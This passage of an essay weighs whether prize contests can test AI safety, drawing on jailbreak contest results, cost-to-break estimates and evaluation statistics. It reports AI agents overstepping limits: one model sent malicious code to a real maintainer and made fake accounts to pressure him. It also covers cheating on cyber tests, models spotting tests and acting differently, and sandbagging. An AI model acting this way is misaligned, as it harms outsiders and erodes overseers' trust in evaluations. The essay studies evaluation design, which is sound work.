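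Small differences in this ranking probably mean little. The design implies at least 125 runs per model, and in 125 runs, one case of cheating would give a rate of 0.8 percent. GPT-6.2 Sol, at 1.1 percent, may therefore be no worse than Astra. The gap between either model and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be due to chance.

Gray Swan still needs the contests despite the tracker, because it uses them to collect new attacks for its benchmarks. It has held 19 since September 2024 and paid out more than $1 million. In the latest, from November 16 to 27, 2026, the share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3 percent against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The range was wider than in late 2025, but the tasks and models had changed, so this isn't evidence that the best models had become safer or the worst more dangerous.

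The reports are uneven. Gray Swan has tested 54 models on the chemical and biological safeguards but only 20 on cheating, and it lists 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra against eight for Gemini 4 Neon. Readers also have to trust the company to a large extent. It keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the test. Gray Swan also works for several of the companies it ranks. It has published very poor results for Google DeepMind, a client and sponsor, which is some evidence that it doesn't shield the companies that pay it.

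In July 2026, a second tester, the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for less than $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. FAR.AI tested older models by a different method, but it also found OpenAI's safeguards stronger than Google's. Because the two testers agree on this, the broad ranking is more believable than it would be from either one's numbers alone.

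## Which safety questions a prize competition can answer

Much of what the public knows about the safety of a new AI model comes from the company that made it, which chooses the tests, runs them and decides what to publish. In a prize competition, the sponsor could make those decisions instead. It could give every model the same tasks, as DARPA did with the vehicles in its competitions, and keep the tasks secret until the scored run so that no company could train for them.

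Prizes also attract people whom a sponsor would not have thought to hire, such as the Melbourne lawyer who led Gray Swan's first Arena. Attacking a language model requires no laboratory and often no programming, so many more people can enter such a contest than could build a driverless truck.

Payment by results suits safety testing even better than it suited vehicles. An evaluator on a fixed fee earns the same whether or not it finds a problem, and may not want to embarrass a client that could hire it again. A contestant paid for each failure it finds has a financial reason to keep looking. The results of a competition are also hard to dismiss. After no vehicle finished the 2004 race, nobody could claim that driverless vehicles were ready to cross a desert.

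### Five conditions for a suitable prize

To answer a safety question, a prize competition first needs an automatic check of success. A program can check whether an agent has crashed a server or stolen a file, but not whether a model's instructions for growing a pathogen would work, and nobody should follow them to find out. Even on hacking tasks, a high score may partly reflect a model's skill at getting around the task. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability.

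The sponsor also needs tasks it can run and publish without causing harm. DARPA could release the Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC) programs because no computers outside the contest ran them, but the winning entry in a contest to plan a biological attack would have to stay secret.

Even a private test of an AI agent can do damage. In July 2026, UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and Anthropic's cyber safeguards were turned off. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, described by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and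 created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute's security team noticed the problem because of unusual data transfers, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. A contest with hundreds of entrants, each running an agent, would have many more chances to go wrong and probably less supervision of each agent.

The access entrants need to a model depends on the safety question. They can test its safeguards on the public version. To measure a dangerous capability, they want the safeguards off, because otherwise a low score may only mean that the model refused. To study what a model tends to do, it helps to read its full chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Järviniemi and colleagues, who work at UK AISI, had both of these kinds of access, but a sponsor could hardly give them to thousands of strangers.

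The problem a competition targets should stay much the same for about two years, roughly the length of each of DARPA's cyber contests. AI models change within months, whereas a desert stays equally hard to cross. In a simulated test by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5, which Anthropic had deployed in June 2026, tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3 percent, and both results were public by late October. A contest on this behavior announced in June would have had little left to study by its final.

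Finally, entrants must gain by revealing failures. DARPA's teams wanted to show what their machines could do, but an AI company that entered its own model in a safety contest would want to hide the model's failures and might submit an unusually cautious version. The sponsor therefore has to pay outsiders enough to make revealing failures worthwhile. Gray Swan's early contests paid only a few dollars per successful attack on average, so someone with an exceptional attack might do better to sell it or save it for a contest with larger prizes.

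The table applies these conditions to the three kinds of safety evaluation.

| Condition | Capability | Safeguards | Tendencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program can check success | Yes for hacking, rarely for biology | Yes, for a specified forbidden action | No |
| Tasks are safe to publish | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Entrants can get the access they need | Partly | Yes | No |
| The target holds still for two years | Partly | No | No |
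| Entrants gain by revealing failures | Yes | Yes | Partly |

Questions about safeguards meet three of the conditions fully and one partly. Questions about hacking capability meet two fully and three partly. A planted software flaw will be just as hard to find in 2028, but a score from 2026 will be a poor guide to the models of 2028. Questions about tendencies meet only one condition fully. A scenario about tidying files is harmless to publish, although a model trained on it might recognise it later. The incentive is only partly right, because paying people for each lapse also gives them a reason to push the model into one.

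A reliable way to check success matters more than a stable target. A sponsor can hold shorter contests if the target changes, but it cannot score the entries without a reliable check.

### Why failures are easier to reward

A contestant who finds a failure can submit the input that caused it, much like a proof of vulnerability (PoV), and the sponsor can run it again. No input can show that failures are absent, so when a contestant reports finding nothing after a month, the sponsor cannot tell from the report whether they tried 10,000 attacks or none.

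If the sponsor instead rewarded the company whose model fails least, a model that refuses every request would win, much as the CGC scoring formula rewarded machines for doing nothing. Adding a test of usefulness would solve that problem, but the sponsor would still have to decide how many runs without a failure are enough.

Suppose a model fails in a share *p* of runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

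(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If a system's true failure rate were above 0.99 percent, it would complete 300 runs without a failure less than one time in 20.

With a failure rate just under the 1 percent limit, an agent that handles 100,000 tasks a day would still fail almost 1,000 times a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million runs without a failure. At $10 a run, which is only a guess, those runs would cost $30 million, about as much as all the prizes in the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC).

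Järviniemi and colleagues obtained this kind of result for Claude Opus 5.5, which delivered no attacks in 300 runs. But they ran each of 100 scenarios three times, so the runs were not independent. If repeats of a scenario always ended the same way, there were effectively only 100 trials, and the limit rises from 1 to 3 percent. The correct limit is probably between those two figures, and it applies only to scenarios like theirs.

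GPT-5.5 also delivered no attacks in its 500 runs, but apparently for a different reason. When Opus 5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly described an attack as harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles and sometimes prepared attacks that it never delivered, so it might well attack if the obstacles were smaller. A prize for delivering no attacks would have rewarded both models equally.

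The calculation also assumes that future inputs will resemble the ones in the test. Attackers' inputs may not, because attackers look for whatever works and learn from their failures. In February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak is an input that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests. A model that had resisted 300 older attacks could still have failed against the new technique on the first try, so the 1 percent limit no longer applies once attackers adapt.

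### When the model recognises the test

A model may also behave well because it has worked out that someone is testing its behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues looked for this in their 100 scenarios. In each, a model received a hacking challenge with a specified target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. Another model, Claude Opus 5, simulated the computers and websites that the tested model tried to reach, so no attack could leave the test.

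Mythos 5 attacked most often, and in its reasoning it considered that it might be in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend) in only 2 percent of runs. Newer Anthropic models raised this possibility much more often and attacked rarely or never. Even with the models' full reasoning, Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models had become better behaved or better at spotting tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about the explanation. A contest that recorded only the number of attacks would be even less likely to show which explanation is right.

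Recognizing a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it tried to deliver malicious code in 32 percent. It might have been more careful if it had believed real people were involved. But its instructions put the targets out of bounds even in the simulation, so the attacks still count against it.

If a model can recognise when it is being tested, a clean record can be much less informative about its failure rate. Suppose a model has 300 clean runs but recognised the test in 270 of them, and would have behaved well in those however it usually behaves. Only the other 30 runs are informative, and they put an upper limit of about 9.5 percent on the failure rate in situations the model doesn't recognise as tests. If it recognised the test in all 300 runs, the clean record sets no upper limit on that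 rate.

Evaluators can't measure how often a model recognizes a test by counting the runs in which it mentions one, because it may suspect a test without saying so. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45 percent of its answers. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so the model could have recognized the test during the task in anywhere from 2 percent to about 45 percent of runs.

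A failure is still useful evidence even if the model describes everything around it as simulated. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described real people this way. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators take bad behavior seriously in such cases. A sponsor could reasonably pay for such a failure and give much less credit for a run without one.

### An AIxCC score for a forbidden action

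A hypothetical contest uses the AIxCC scoring formula to test an agent that pays a small company's bills. The agent may send money only to accounts on an approved list. An entrant can earn 2 points for an input that makes the agent break this rule, and 6 points for a patch, which here means a filter or set of instructions that stops the attack while letting the agent pay ordinary bills. The entrant finds an attack after a quarter of the available time, submits a patch at the halfway point and correctly bundles the two.

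| Submission | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 2 × (0.5 + 0.75/2) | 1.75 |
| Patch | 6 × (0.5 + 0.5/2) | 4.5 |
| Bundle | 0.5 × (1.75 + 4.5) | 3.125 |
| Total | | 9.375 |

A program can easily check whether an attack worked by comparing the agent's payments with the approved list. Deciding how many flaws the entrant has found is much harder. The AIxCC organisers could trace proofs of vulnerability to a flaw in the code, but a language model has no faulty line. If the entrant rewords the attack in 200 ways and all of them work, the attacks could score 1.75 points as one flaw or 350 points as 200. The payment records can't show which score is right, and the higher one is close to Team Atlanta's winning total of 392.8.

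The patch has a similar problem, because a filter that blocks all 200 versions may let the next one through. The organisers could test the filter against every rival's attacks, as they did in AIxCC, but some wrong patches still passed the automatic checks there. A sentence also has far more possible variations than most software flaws.

The score can't measure the agent's tendencies, because the payment looks the same whether the agent ignored the rule, misunderstood it or believed a forged approval. Which of these happened is the main question in a test of tendencies, but it hardly matters in a test of safeguards, because the money has gone in every case.

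Järviniemi and colleagues had to run a series of experiments to answer such a question about Mythos 5, which had described its real target as part of the exercise. They added up to 16 clarifications to the summary that the model relied on to continue its task, for example that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets. They ran 25 trials at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every trial with all 16, although when asked directly it often answered that this would harm a real person. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 trials.

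Researchers concluded that the model was probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it favored conclusions that let it finish the task. They had good evidence, because every clearly invalid argument they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. But a scoring server could not investigate each entry this way. Even these results depended partly on an imperfect judge, since another AI model had classified the behavior.

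The sponsor might use an AI judge in the contest as well. Suppose the agent deliberately breaks a rule in 50 of 10,000 runs. A judge that detects 95 percent of real violations and wrongly flags 2 percent of compliant runs would report about 48 real violations and 199 false ones. About four-fifths of the prize money would go to false alarms. The accuracy multiplier wouldn't help, because the same judge would decide which submissions were accurate. Entrants would also soon learn which compliant behavior the judge tends to misread.

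### Replies to these objections

Sponsors can keep up with rapidly changing models by holding short, repeated rounds, as Gray Swan does. This works well for safeguards, where a few weeks is long enough to find many attacks. But each round needs new tasks, and scores from different rounds are hard to compare. A sponsor could make the comparison easier by including the same old model in every round. If attackers do much better against that model in a later round, the tasks have probably become easier or the attackers more skilled.

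Secret test servers, such as the one that ran the TrojAI detectors, help with tasks that are dangerous to publish or that companies might train on. They are less effective when an AI model is being tested, because the model has to read the task. If the model runs on its developer's computers, the developer may be able to keep a copy of the task, so the sponsor needs either an agreement about records or a version of the model to run on its own computers.

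Keeping a test secret doesn't stop a model from recognising it. In an experiment described in April 2026, UK AISI placed an AI agent called OpenClaw in a closed test environment. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name and inferred who was operating it.

Experts can judge results when no program can. In a bounty scheme, they can consider each report separately, without having to rank all the participants by a fixed date. UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have explored adapting vulnerability disclosure to the safeguards of AI systems. The difficulty is the number of reports, since Gray Swan's 2025 agent contest produced more than 62,000 successful attacks. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 5,200 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work. A sponsor would need software to sort the reports and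 could reserve the experts for disputes and random checks. It should also publish the experts' reasons for their decisions.

A sponsor can also offer prizes for better tests, so that experts judge a few methods instead of thousands of results. UK AISI announced a bounty for new evaluations in November 2024. This may be the most promising kind of prize for studying tendencies, because the sponsor could train a bad habit into some models, leave others alone, and see which tests tell them apart. UK AISI has used a roughly similar exercise, called an auditing game, to compare ten ways of detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it can. As in TrojAI, though, a planted habit may be easier to find than one that a model develops by itself.

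### Evaluators with inside access

Some safety questions are about the company developing a model as much as the model itself. One is how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, which matters because faster progress could leave less time to prepare for dangerous abilities. Outsiders attacking a public model can't answer this, because the evidence includes unreleased models, computing budgets and staff records.

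METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the question from inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen staff interviews. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free. This differed from an ordinary paid contract but still required Anthropic's agreement.

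METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. A contest could have measured how well the models performed, but could not have shown why they were improving.

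The work was also fairly cheap. At $200,000 per person per year, METR's staff time would have cost about $106,000, roughly a third of the prize pool in Gray Swan's largest contest. This estimate excludes the free model use and the time Anthropic's employees spent helping, and good evaluators may cost much more.

The greater limitation was on what METR could publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and used it on most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there had been redactions, but readers have to trust its judgment about evidence they can't see, whereas spectators at the finish line in 2005 could watch Stanley arrive.

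METR has shown some willingness to criticise its host publicly, which is better evidence of independence than a promise would be. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a survey about model use.

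Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its requirements and says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. But an evaluator that owns no shares and takes no fees still needs the company to give it access again. Someone who attacks a public model for a prize doesn't have to worry about this, unless the company also funds the prize.

Inside access can also provide a common measure. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. Outsiders would still find such an assessment hard to repeat. When Anthropic admitted six METR employees to its offices, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes'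 *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Contests are easier to repeat, at least when the sponsor publishes the successful attacks and the model is still available.

Hired evaluators are more useful than contest entrants when they find nothing. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four models that found no confirmed sabotage, and it describes the methods, so readers can judge how hard the evaluators looked. A contest that paid only for confirmed sabotage would have paid nobody, and the entrants would have had little reason to write up what they had tried. A sponsor that wanted to learn from such a contest would have to record the failed attempts and probably pay someone to analyse them.
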